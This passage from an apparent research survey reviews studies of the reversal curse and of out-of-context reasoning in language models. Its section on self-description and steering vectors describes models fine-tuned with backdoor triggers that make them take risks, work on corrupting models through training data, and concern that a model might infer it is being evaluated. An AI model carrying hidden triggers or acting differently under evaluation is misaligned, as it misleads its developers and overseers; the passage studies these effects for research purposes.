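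A task with made-up code words shows why names should stay intact. The model saw statements that one entity was a feature of another. Half of the pairs appeared in both orders, and the test asked for the missing reverses of the rest. Accuracy depended on the number of words in each entity's name:

| Training | 2 words | 3 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
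| Entity-preserving reversal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random segments, k = 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| Random segments, k = 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Word reversal trains the model on the answer only with its words in reverse order, so the model has to put them back in order, which becomes harder as names get longer. Kitouni and colleagues found the same weakness when they reversed single tokens.

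On Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a model given all six facts about a person gave the full name 99.0% of the time after training with entity-preserving reversal and 99.8% with random segment reversal. Standard training, token reversal and word reversal all scored zero. When only the last name was required, word reversal scored 99.3% and entity-preserving reversal 0.3%, because a model that has learned a name as a unit must produce its beginning first. No method could identify a person from a birth date alone, because the name in a reversed biography comes after all the facts, so the model links it to the whole set rather than to any single fact. Kitouni and colleagues later reached 68% on this task, with a tenth as many people.

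Reverse training also worked in the case where BICO had failed. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the fictitious celebrities. For celebrities whose name had come first in training, the model's accuracy at giving the name rose from zero to 99.0% with random segments. For those whose description had come first, its accuracy at giving the description rose from 4% to 70%.

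The results for real celebrities are far more modest. The team pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, giving the baseline two trillion tokens of ordinary text and the reverse-trained models one trillion in both directions, so all the models used the same amount of computation. With ten tries at naming a celebrity from a parent, the baseline and the token-reversal model each succeeded 3.9% of the time, and the best reverse-trained model 10.4%. With one try, the baseline succeeded 0.9% of the time and the best model 3.6%. Small models know few such facts in either direction, so the test is weak evidence of how much a larger model would gain.

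Reverse training takes more computation than standard training, but it gets more out of a limited supply of text. On nine general benchmarks, a standard model trained on one trillion tokens averaged 47.5%. Random segment reversal of the same text raised this to 48.8%. Using the extra computation to train on a trillion tokens of new text instead raised it to 49.4%. A developer who has run out of text would therefore have a reason to use the method even if they didn't need the model to answer reversed questions, though a gain of 1.3 points in one small model is weak evidence.

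In the same month, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar repair for fine-tuning in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*. Their method uses another language model to divide each sentence into meaningful chunks, then shuffles or reverses their order. Golovneva and colleagues object that this takes extra computation and that nobody knows whether it would work on long pretraining documents.

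Lv and colleagues have a more basic reservation, similar to one Berglund's team expressed on LessWrong. They think such repairs encourage a model to memorise reversed text without improving its reasoning. That doesn't matter if the only goal is correct answers, but careless reversal can also teach false inferences, since "Alice likes Bob" doesn't mean that Bob likes Alice. When Kitouni and colleagues reversed the order of entities without marking the change, the model drew the wrong conclusion 44% of the time. Adding a marker reduced this to zero.

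Golovneva and colleagues call the reversal curse a "surprising failure" and contrast it with a child's ability to learn the general rule from a few examples. They say it persists because many facts appear only rarely, and so perhaps in only one order, even in a text collection as large as the internet. They don't discuss safety. Guo and colleagues come a little closer in their ethics statement, where they warn that the generated text may show gender and racial bias. That would count as a safety concern only under a broad definition, and it applies to any model trained on internet text.

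### Recognising a fact without recalling it

All of these tests require the model to produce the missing name or description. Wu, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning*, instead had BERT classify sentences by whether they matched a person with the right description. BERT was right about 99% of the time in the reverse direction, and the researchers concluded that it is immune to the reversal curse.

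This doesn't follow, because the name is already in the sentence and BERT only has to classify the sentence as true or false. The team created false sentences by replacing the thirty original names with thirty new ones, and used the same new names in training and testing. It seems BERT could therefore do well by learning which names were replacements, without connecting any name to a description. In a later experiment on sets of names, the team found that BERT tended to reject sentences with unfamiliar words and accept those with repeated ones. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could help to build medical knowledge graphs, which record how diseases and symptoms are related. They present the reversal curse as a failure of elementary deduction and urge caution about such uses, but they are concerned with reliable medical data, not advanced AI.

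Next-token models can also use a reversed fact when the answer is among the options they are shown. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the fictitious celebrities and gave them multiple-choice questions with four options. When the name had come first in training, the models matched the right name to a description between 65% and 78% of the time (guessing would give 25%). Without the options, they almost never produced the name.

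When the description had come first in training, by contrast, the models could supply the name almost perfectly without answer options. But when given options, they scored only 22% to 31%, little better than guessing.

Lin and colleagues attribute both results to what they call a thinking bias. When a question contains names, the models start from those names to recall facts. If the name came first in training, they can recall each candidate's description and compare it with the question. If the description came first, they cannot recall it from the name. When the team asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before answering, between 70% and 100% of the recalled facts had a name as their subject. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but wrote that Xavier Pendleton did and chose him as its answer.

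The team treats the multiple-choice results as a counterexample to the claim that models don't understand that A and B are equivalent. But by the team's own explanation, the model need not reverse anything. It recalls the description from each name, in the trained order, so the results are compatible with everything Berglund and colleagues found. The look-up table also explains the successes, because the options put the name in the prompt and training has filled that name's row. It doesn't explain the failures with description-first facts, where the description is also in the prompt and its row is full. Something in the model seems to determine where the look-up starts, and the table doesn't represent it.

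The bias was hard to remove. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of three made no difference, and adding example questions helped only with the people in those examples. Lin and colleagues also retested the method of Lv and colleagues. For name-first facts, it raised the score on naming people without answer options from 0.3% to 92.1% in the smaller Llama 2 model, which independently supports the original result. But multiple-choice accuracy stayed close to chance on description-first facts and fell from about 65% to 50–55% on name-first facts.

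The team suspects that the bias comes from pretraining. In a sample of Wikipedia sentences that contain a person's name, 76.9% had a name as the subject. This figure is suggestive, but the team overstates the evidence in calling the causal link strong, since nobody trained a model on text with the opposite pattern. A further test makes it unlikely that the bias arises because names are short and therefore easier to use. The gap between name-first and description-first facts remained when the team used invented names about as long as the descriptions.

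Lin and colleagues describe the reversal curse as a "recently debated" phenomenon that raises doubts about whether models understand their training documents. In an appendix on social impact, they hope for more reliable and robust AI systems and expect no negative effects, because the work studies limitations and uses harmless data.

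## The reversal curse as a test of model designs and learning theories, 2025 to 2026

By 2025, researchers were using the reversal curse to compare network designs and ways of learning. Several groups reused Berglund and colleagues' fictitious celebrities, and others wrote their own tests. Developers of models that don't predict strictly from left to right have a reason to run such tests, since a good score would show an advantage over the usual design.

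### LLaDA and the Chinese poems

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. It trains in essentially the same way as the much smaller models of Kitouni and colleagues, by predicting hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides, with the share of tokens hidden varying at random. To write an answer, the model starts with a row of blanks after the prompt and predicts them all at once. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about, blanks out the others and predicts them again, until no blanks remain.

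The team tested LLaDA on 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems, without any fine-tuning on the task. Given one line, the model had to supply either the next or the previous one. Allen-Zhu and Li had done the same with sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*. These are the scores in the preprint, with the ratio between them added:

| Model | Next line | Previous line | Previous as a share of next |
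|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 | 50% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 | 87% |

Nie and colleagues conclude that LLaDA overcomes the reversal curse and outperforms both other models by a large margin in the reverse direction. But its margin over Qwen2.5 is 4.4 points, or about 22 pairs, which could easily be due to chance.

The small gap between LLaDA's two scores is also hard to interpret because its forward score is so low. A model that knew no poems would have no gap. LLaDA may know fewer poems than GPT-4o but be able to recite each one in both directions. It would also get similar scores if it knew some pairs of lines only forwards and others only backwards. The published table doesn't show how many pairs it got right in both directions, which would be needed to distinguish these two cases.

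The models' training data also differ. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens and LLaDA on 2.3 trillion. The team had trained autoregressive models on LLaDA's data for other comparisons, but the poem results don't include them. The other two models also score well above zero in reverse, perhaps because commentaries on famous poems quote the lines in various orders. The poem test is therefore decent evidence that LLaDA recalls text more evenly in both directions, but weak evidence that it recalls more text.

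Nie and colleagues describe difficulty with reversal as an inherent limitation of left-to-right prediction. In their impact statement, they mention energy use, harmful content and bias as problems that diffusion models share with other language models. They don't give concern about advanced AI as a reason for the work.

### Why hiding words helps

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that masking during training only partly explains why LLaDA can recall the previous line. LLaDA sometimes saw the second line with the first one hidden, so it learned to predict the first from the second. But the hidden text was then to the left of the visible text, while in a reversed question the blank comes after the visible text. A model could learn to fill a blank before "Paris" without learning to fill one after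 it.

They explain the transfer with a model that has a single attention layer. When the model fills a blank, each visible word B adds to the score of each possible answer A. The amount it adds is

α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is how strongly B supports A, and α is how much the blank attends to B. In most current language models, position affects only α, so Y is the same whichever side of the blank B is on. Suppose Y is 4, and α is 0.5 when the blank comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. B then adds 2.0 to A's score in the first case and 1.2 in the second. If training only on blanks that come first raises Y to 6, these contributions rise to 3.0 and 1.8, even though the model was not trained on the second case.

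In terms of the earlier look-up table, training a masked model on "Barrington director" does change the row for "director" whenever "Barrington" is hidden and "director" is visible. The model can then use the same row when the order changes.

Jeon and colleagues prove that this kind of update helps with both questions. Let p be the model's probabilities when the blank comes first and q its probabilities when the blank comes second. The gradients of the two losses with respect to B's entries in Y have the dot product

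α₁ × α₂ × [(1 − p(A)) × (1 − q(A)) + sum of p(C) × q(C) over all wrong answers C]

Every term is positive, so a small enough step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. The theorem doesn't cover changes to the attention itself, so it can't predict the model's final accuracy. The blank also has to keep attending to B after the order changes. For RoPE, the most common way of encoding position, the team proves that the attention scores in the two orders are positively correlated, but only under statistical assumptions that it calls an idealisation.

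The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers changed only the encoding of position. Each training sequence contained a lowercase token, its uppercase partner somewhere to the right, and zeros elsewhere. The model had to name the lowercase token from the uppercase one. These are the percentages correct for sequences of 10 and 20 tokens:

| Encoding of position | Trained order, 10 | Reverse, 10 | Trained order, 20 | Reverse, 20 |
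|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute positions | 98.3 | 11.5 | 97.8 | 27.8 |
| RoPE | 99.3 | 43.1 | 97.4 | 55.7 |
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

With absolute position encodings, Y depends on B's position. ALiBi only adds a distance penalty to the attention score, so it disturbs attention less than RoPE does. All three models were trained to fill in hidden tokens, yet their reverse accuracy on the shorter sequences ranged from 11.5% to 99.8%, so masking alone doesn't determine the result. A one-layer autoregressive model scored 99.8% in the trained order and zero in reverse.

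These sequences contain no relation between the two tokens, so the model learns only that they go together. A model that treated language the same way would infer "Bob likes Alice" from "Alice likes Bob". Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how a model learns that "parent of" is the inverse of "child of", or when it shouldn't reverse a statement.

### One stored fact or two

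Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked whether a model that can answer in both directions has stored a single fact. They compared BERT's fill-in-the-blank training with a modified form of ordinary next-token prediction. In the modified form, the model saw each fact twice in a row, first with some words hidden and then in full, and was trained only on the full version. When the name is hidden in the first copy, the model has to produce it after reading the description, which in effect gives the model text in the reverse order.

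In both cases, many of the other facts in the training data appeared in both directions. The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding the first item of a fact, such as the celebrity's name. These are the percentages of reversed questions answered correctly:

| Dataset | Fill in the blanks | Hidden copy, then full text | Either method, first item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
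| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictitious celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Training must therefore sometimes require the model to predict the item that the reversed question will ask for, because seeing text on both sides is not enough. But with fill-in-the-blank training on the invented symbols, only models that had to predict both items succeeded reliably.

The team also compared the models' internal activations just before they answered. If the models stored a fact and its reverse as one item, the activations for the two should be closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts, but they weren't. A simple classifier failed to find any consistent change in activations from a fact to its reverse. With the hidden-copy method, it couldn't distinguish that change from the change to an unrelated fact. With fill-in-the-blank training, it mostly confused it with the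 change to another fact about the same item. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions separately.

This part of the evidence is weaker. The answer to the forward question is the description and the answer to the reverse question is the name, so activations just before the answer should differ even if both questions draw on a single memory. The distances are averages over only 20 facts. The paper is also inconsistent about which method groups facts by subject more strongly, naming the hidden-copy method in the results and fill-in-the-blank training in the discussion. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier could detect only linear patterns.

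Jeon's team emphasises shared storage, which is consistent with Coda-Forno's results because the two teams mean different things by "forward" and "reverse". In Jeon's analysis, both questions ask for A given B and use the entry Y(A, B), and only the position of the blank changes. The question that asks for B given A uses a different entry, Y(B, A). If A is never hidden, training never strengthens Y(A, B), so the model should fail when asked for A given B, as Coda-Forno's team found. On both accounts, masked training works by teaching the model the fact twice, once in each direction.

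### The binding account

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, regard such repairs as avoiding the problem, because the two directions still don't form one piece of knowledge. They wanted a model that learns the reversal rule from examples and applies it to facts it has seen in only one direction.

To their surprise, an ordinary autoregressive transformer could do this under one condition. They invented thousands of entities, linked by six pairs of inverse relations, and represented each entity with a single vector instead of a name. They trained models on many facts in both directions, and on facts about other entities in only one direction, then tested them on the missing reverses. Models with 1 to 18 layers achieved a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.975. This measure is the average over test questions of 1 if the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if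 it ranks it second, and so on. The scores are slightly inflated because they come from whichever saved version of each model did best on the test.

When the researchers gave each entity a two-token name, such as a first name and surname, accuracy fell to 0.0% for every standard design they tried. This suggests that learning the rule isn't the main obstacle. Zhu and colleagues had found no sign of the rule after training on 140 reversible pairs, but they used far fewer examples.

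Wang and Sun link the failure to the binding problem, a question from cognitive science about how a brain combines information held in different places into one object or idea. One of the two causes they suggest is that a model represents Mary Stone in its lower layers when it reads her name, but in its upper layers when it is about to produce the name. Nothing forces the two representations to match, so what the model learns about one need not affect the other. Grosse and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for the effect of word order on influence scores.

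The other suggested cause is that learning about one entity disturbs the representations of others with similar names. Suppose a layer represents two entities by the vectors a and b, and that α and β are the activations of the units that produce them. (Here α has nothing to do with attention.) One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes a by

−η × (α·α) × ∂L/∂a − η × (α·β) × ∂L/∂b

The first term is the change the model needs to make to a, and the second is a change meant for b. If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then α·α is 2 and α·β is 1, so a receives b's correction at half the weight of its own.

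To fix the mismatch, Wang and Sun trained a model to predict the internal representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name. This follows Yann LeCun's proposed joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The lower layers turn a name into a vector, and the upper layers must pick out the right vector from the others in the same batch of training examples. An entity therefore has the same representation whether the model is reading about it or predicting it.

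This design scored 0.864 with one lower and one upper layer, apparently on the same measure as before. It scored 0.533 with three of each, and 0.230 with three lower and eighteen upper layers. Wang and Sun expected this decline because interference should build up from layer to layer. Scores also fell as more entities shared a first name or surname. Replacing part of the lower layers with a memory layer, which can give each name almost its own slot, raised performance considerably. Wider layers with nearly the same number of parameters helped much less. The memory layer did not improve a standard transformer, so the improvement seems to require both the new design and the memory layer.

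These results show that removing the two problems is enough for reversal in an artificial world. They are less informative about why a commercial model fails, since nobody has shown that the same interference stops GPT-4o from recalling the previous line of a poem. Wang and Sun acknowledge how much they built in by hand. They had to know where in the network the entities would be represented, and the memory layer relies on a one-to-one match between names and things.

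They also respond to the LessWrong commenter who had asked why anyone should care about reversal. Suppose a model learns in training that X equals 5, Y equals 3, and X plus Y equals Z. It can add 5 and 3 and connect 8 with Z, but to use Z in another sum it must store the fact in reverse, as "Z equals 8". A model that can do this during training can build long chains of deductions.

Wang and Sun tested this on puzzles with roughly 400 to 6,500 facts each. Their design outperformed OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in the prompt and could write out their reasoning. The comparison is uneven, because Wang and Sun had trained their model on exactly this type of problem. It is also small, with only 20 puzzles at each level of difficulty. Still, the puzzles are a case where reversal would be useful beyond answering questions about celebrities.

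The paper presents the curse as a clue to weaknesses in current models and doesn't appeal to AI risk. Its funders include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also helped fund the original reversal curse paper.

### Learning from the prompt and from fine-tuning

Berglund and colleagues had reported briefly that GPT-3 could reverse facts in its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, a team at Google DeepMind made this into a controlled comparison. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the fictitious celebrities and, in a separate condition, put the same entire dataset in the prompt. They then measured to which of four names the model assigned the highest probability after a description.

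With the data in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, even though guessing would be right 25% of the time. It did worse than chance because it was biased towards names it had been trained to produce after a description, whatever the question was. A score near zero on this test therefore reflects both a failure to learn the right name and a learned bias towards wrong ones.

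Putting the data in the prompt had a smaller advantage on other material. One dataset had a hundred statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The nonsense words seem to have been part of the difficulty, because the model also became much worse at using the celebrity data in its prompt when the team replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

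A richer dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, again with invented words. On this dataset, fine-tuning alone gave better than chance results on reversed questions. The team suggests that related facts gave the model another way to infer the answer. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can also use the wings as evidence that eagles are birds. This qualifies the original finding, since most real facts are linked to others in this way, while there are almost no related facts about the invented celebrities.

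The proposed remedy is to let the model reason about the data before training on it. The team prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also showed it the full dataset, asked it to write out what followed from each document combined with the rest, and added all the generated text to the fine-tuning data. On the celebrities, the fine-tuned model then did about as well as the model with everything in its prompt, and on several other tests it did better. It still struggled with categories about which the training data contained only one fact.

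Reverse training applies a fixed rule to every sentence, whereas a language model can write "glon are less dangerous than femp" and leave "Alice likes Bob" unreversed. Using a model takes extra computation before training, and any mistakes in the generated text become training data. The team tested only Gemini models. It says the work is meant to be of practical use and to improve understanding of learning, and doesn't mention AI risk.

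### How large the effect is in newer models

Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on facts in one order and tested them in the other. Three were autoregressive, including Qwen3.5 4B, which they chose in order to see whether a model built for reasoning would escape the problem. The other two were the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream. These are the percentages correct in the reverse direction, averaged over three runs:

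| Facts in training | Two diffusion models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 48.3 and 50.0 | 15.9 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Child, then parent | 43.7 and 54.0 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| T-REx (general facts) | 81.5 and 35.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

In the trained order, the two Qwen models scored between 70.7% and 100% on every dataset. The reversal curse is almost as severe as it was in 2023 when newer autoregressive models of this size answer directly. The diffusion models do far better, but they still lose between 11 and 48 points when the order changes. The team found Dream less consistent than LLaDA, possibly because Dream's developers had started from an autoregressive model. Since the parents and children come from Berglund and colleagues' celebrity data, some of the correct answers may come from the models' earlier training.

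The models could write at most 32 tokens per answer, which leaves little room for reasoning. Jeon and colleagues argue, correctly, that written reasoning helps a model use facts it has already recalled but doesn't guarantee that it can recall them. A model can sometimes recall a fact by listing candidates and checking each one in the direction it learned, as GPT-4 did for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This works for someone famous, whom the model is likely to list, but would probably fail for someone obscure.

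No model in the table has more than about 8 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, shows a large gap on the poems, though a much smaller one than in the fine-tuning tests. Wang and Sun's puzzles don't show whether o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro have a similar gap, because the prompts contained the facts. A better test would use facts that appear in only one order in a large model's training data, and compare the model's direct answers with those it gives after writing out its reasoning.

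## Out-of-context reasoning as a question about learning in weights, 2024 to 2026

In the 2023 chatbot experiments, each fact appeared explicitly in the training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues asked whether a model could work out a fact that no training document states. They were concerned that censoring training data might not remove dangerous knowledge. A developer might delete every text on how to make a dangerous pathogen but leave hints elsewhere, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory methods. A model that can combine those hints could still work out the deleted information.

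In each experiment, the team picks a harmless fact z, such as the identity of a city, and generates documents that depend on z without stating it. It fine-tunes a model on these documents, then asks questions that the model can answer reliably only if it has inferred z. The questions differ in form from the training documents, none of which appear in the prompt. The team calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning because the model has to draw one conclusion from many observations.

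### Hidden cities and functions

In the first task, the training data called Paris "City 50337" and gave its approximate distance or direction from hundreds of other cities. The team left out every city within 2,000 km so that the model couldn't identify Paris from a close neighbour. Four other large cities also had code numbers. After fine-tuning on about 5,000 statements per city, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. When asked which of five foods people eat in the city, with the wrong options taken from nearby countries, it gave the right food an average probability of 57% (guessing would give 20%).

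In the second task, 19 simple functions had random names, and each training example asked for one function's output on one input. For example, a function might divide by three and round down, turning 19 into 6. These are the average probabilities that GPT-3.5 gave the right answers after training. The baseline is the probability it gave the same answers when the prompt named a different function.

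| Question | Right function named | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Write the function's definition | 43% | 3% |
| Choose a description in words | 74% | 20% |
| Give an input that produces a certain output | 60% | 11% |
| Apply one function to the result of another | 23% | 8% |

The definitions are the most striking result, because the model had been trained to output only numbers. It also did well on functions with large random constants, such as x + 883, so it was probably not recalling definitions and examples that appeared together in its pretraining data.

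The 60% for finding an input is compatible with the reversal curse, even though training always gave the input first. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model could use what it already knew about inverting functions. A model that has inferred "x + 14" can subtract 14 without having stored any reversed pair, whereas the facts about fictitious celebrities followed no rule that a model could invert.

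The result for combining functions is weaker because the team trained the model on combinations of eight of the functions before testing it on the others. The margin over the baseline is also uncertain. It is 15 points in the conference version's results table but 6 in the preprint's text.

Two further tasks required the model to pool evidence from many documents. In one, it was trained on single tosses of biased coins. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 tosses at 90% confidence. The models were not very accurate when asked for the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a consistently higher probability. The team could use these probabilities to identify the training coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. In the other task, the model was told whether sums of hidden zeros and ones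 were odd or even, and it gave the correct values a probability of 80%.

In these four tasks, the hidden fact was about something with a name, such as "City 50337", and the model could attach what it learned to that name. A fifth task had no such names. Each document showed three inputs and their outputs from one of two functions, without saying which function it was or that there were two. GPT-3.5 did poorly at identifying the two functions, though better than the baseline.

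Fine-tuning beat putting the examples in the prompt, the opposite of what the Google DeepMind team found with the fictitious celebrities. The comparison was uneven, since the prompt held at most 200 examples, while fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant ones. The model also wasn't allowed to write out its reasoning about the examples in the prompt. But it isn't surprising that the results differ, because with the celebrities the model only had to find a stated fact and reverse it, whereas here it had to extract a pattern from many noisy or uninformative examples.

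Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, but they call the ability unreliable. It varied between training runs and with the wording of the prompt, and GPT-3.5 often failed on functions that both multiply and add. The researchers think models of that time were unlikely to show the ability where it would matter for safety. The experiments are only a first step towards answering the question about pathogens, because they did not test whether a model could rebuild a real body of knowledge that had been removed.

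Safety concerns clearly prompted the work. Owain Evans, who led the chatbot project, had the initial idea, and three of the researchers did the work on a fellowship at Constellation, an AI safety research centre. Roger Grosse, who led the influence-function study, was also on the team. The results themselves are probabilities of naming cities and functions, which anyone can state without mentioning censorship or risk.

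### Models that describe their own habits

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, tested whether models could describe a habit of their own rather than identify a hidden city. They fine-tuned models to choose the riskier of two options in a range of invented situations, without labelling either option as risky. The models then described themselves as risk-loving. In a harder version, a model took risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the researchers tested whether it could report having this backdoor. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this work with the hidden-city work because in both cases a model infers a pattern common to many training examples.

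A model that can report its own habits, such as taking risks, seems closer to situational awareness than one that can name a city. But it could do this without having observed itself, because training might make the idea of risk more active whenever the model writes anything, including a description of itself.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, is subtitled "New ways to corrupt LLMs". Evans lists it as inductive out-of-context reasoning and particularly recommends its experiments involving Hitler, US presidents and the Terminator. The danger in *Connecting the Dots* was that a model might learn something its developers tried to hide. The subtitle of the 2025 paper points to a different danger, that somebody might use training data to change how a model behaves, which is also a concern in research on emergent misalignment.

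### A single added vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for what changes inside a model during this kind of training. They reused the risk, city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They trained it with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction. If a layer turns its input x into Wx, LoRA changes the output to

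Wx + BAx

where A and B are narrow matrices that training adjusts. The correction BAx can differ for every input. A steering vector is simpler, since it adds the same vector v each time:

Wx + v

The team applied LoRA to a single layer and compared the corrections it made on 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the corrections lay along the same line, which suggests that LoRA had learned something close to a steering vector. However, the measure ignores sign, so corrections in opposite directions would also count as a match.

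A better test is to replace LoRA with a fixed vector. When the team extracted the common direction from LoRA and added it to the original model, the model could do the function task, though less reliably. Training a vector directly, with the model's weights frozen, worked at least as well as LoRA on the risk, city and function tasks.

For a hidden city, the proposed mechanism works in three steps:

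1. The model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, and its later layers use this to answer questions about distance, country or food. The code name "City 12345" doesn't activate it.
2. Training adds a vector wherever the code name appears and adjusts it to improve the predicted distances. A vector that makes the later layers treat the code name as Tokyo improves all of these predictions at once.
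3. The later layers have not changed. When a question asks what people eat in City 12345, they process the altered activation as they would process Tokyo, and the model gives a Japanese food.

On this account, the model learns only the link between a new name and an old idea, and the surprising answers come from abilities it already had. The same applies to the risk task. The researchers identified the words that some of the vectors promoted most strongly. For a model trained to avoid risk, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, along with the unrelated word "clarinet".

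Wang, Engels and colleagues call this a "fuzzy hypothesis", and some of their results complicate it. The trained vectors looked very different from the obvious candidate for step 2, which is the difference between the model's usual activation for Tokyo and its activation for the code name. Repeating the training from a new random start also gave a different vector. Many vectors seem able to produce the effect, and nobody has shown what they have in common.

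The explanation may also be too narrow. When the team applied LoRA to every layer, Gemma learned the training tasks but showed almost no out-of-context reasoning about functions or cities. GPT-3.5 did show such reasoning, but OpenAI has not published the method used to fine-tune it, so the model may have used a different mechanism. Neither LoRA nor a steering vector got Gemma to report its own backdoor.

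A fixed vector could, however, produce the backdoor behaviour itself, with the model taking risks only when the trigger was present. This is surprising because the team added the same vector whether or not the trigger was there. They suggest that the vector makes the last token attend more strongly to the trigger, which can happen only if the prompt contains one. Restoring the last token's original attention pattern in every layer removed the effect, which supports this explanation.

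The introduction gives a safety reason for the work, which is that a model might infer from scattered facts that it is being evaluated. MATS, the fellowship that supported the reversal curse project, also supported part of this one, and Neel Nanda supervised it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reuses the method to extract a single vector for a fine-tuned behaviour. It says the earlier paper demonstrated the mechanism, which is stronger wording than the earlier paper uses.

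In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) also trained only a few vectors, the embeddings that represent newly added tokens at the model's input. They trained on statements such as a < b and b < c, then tested whether the model could infer a < c. The models mostly did better than chance on these questions and on similar ones about equality and inclusion, but they were not consistent from one question to the next.

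The team's analysis suggests that most of the reasoning happens during training. In an invented example, training places the three embeddings along a line, with a at 1, b at 2 and c at 3, so the model can compare a with c directly, without recalling b. Treutlein and colleagues had also concluded that their models probably inferred the hidden facts during fine-tuning rather than when they answered.

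### How a model combines two facts

Other questions require a model to retrieve one fact and use it to find another, as in "When was Barack's wife born?" In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data also included many two-step conclusions drawn from 95% of these facts, but none that used the other 5%.

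The model learned its training data almost perfectly within 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on new two-step conclusions from the 95% had reached at most 9.2%. With about 50 times as much training, that accuracy rose to almost 100%, a late improvement that researchers call grokking. Accuracy on conclusions from the 5% stayed at zero even after two million steps.

To find out why, the team copied activations between questions to see which ones changed the answer, and also translated activations into the words they most favoured. In the eight-layer model, the process works like this:

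1. By layer 5, at the word "wife", the model has combined "Barack" and "wife" and retrieved "Michelle".
2. At the words "born in", the lower layers mostly carry the relation upwards without using it.
3. Between layers 5 and 8, the model combines "Michelle" with "born in" and retrieves "1964".

The model therefore needs the second fact in its upper layers. If Michelle's birth year appears in training only as a separate fact, the lower layers can store it, and training doesn't reward the model for storing another copy higher up. The upper layers then lack the fact when the model needs it in step 3. Grosse and colleagues had also suspected that layers don't share stored facts when they tried to explain the effect of word order. When Wang, Yue and colleagues made the upper and lower halves of the network share weights, the model did learn to draw conclusions from the 5%, though slowly.

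This also suggests why grokking happens. In one of the experiments, memorising everything would mean storing about 314,000 facts and conclusions, while the two-step process needs at most two copies of each of the 40,000 facts. Training with a penalty on large weights gradually favours the solution that stores less. A stronger penalty made grokking faster, as expected under this explanation.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, extended the same dataset and found a third stage of learning. Their model first memorised the data, then learned to combine familiar facts, and then slowly learned to use a fact it had seen only on its own, as long as that fact came first in the chain. It still failed when the fact came second. This is consistent with the earlier study, which had tested only questions in which the model had seen both facts only on their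 own. Ye and colleagues attribute the third stage to similarities with facts the model had already learned to combine, and call this kind of generalisation fragile.

They could also read the intermediate answer, "Michelle" in the example, from the model's activations 92% of the time in the first stage, when the model could not yet answer new questions. Finding an answer inside a model is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it. Success on new questions correlated with the model representing Michelle in nearly the same way whichever question had led to her.

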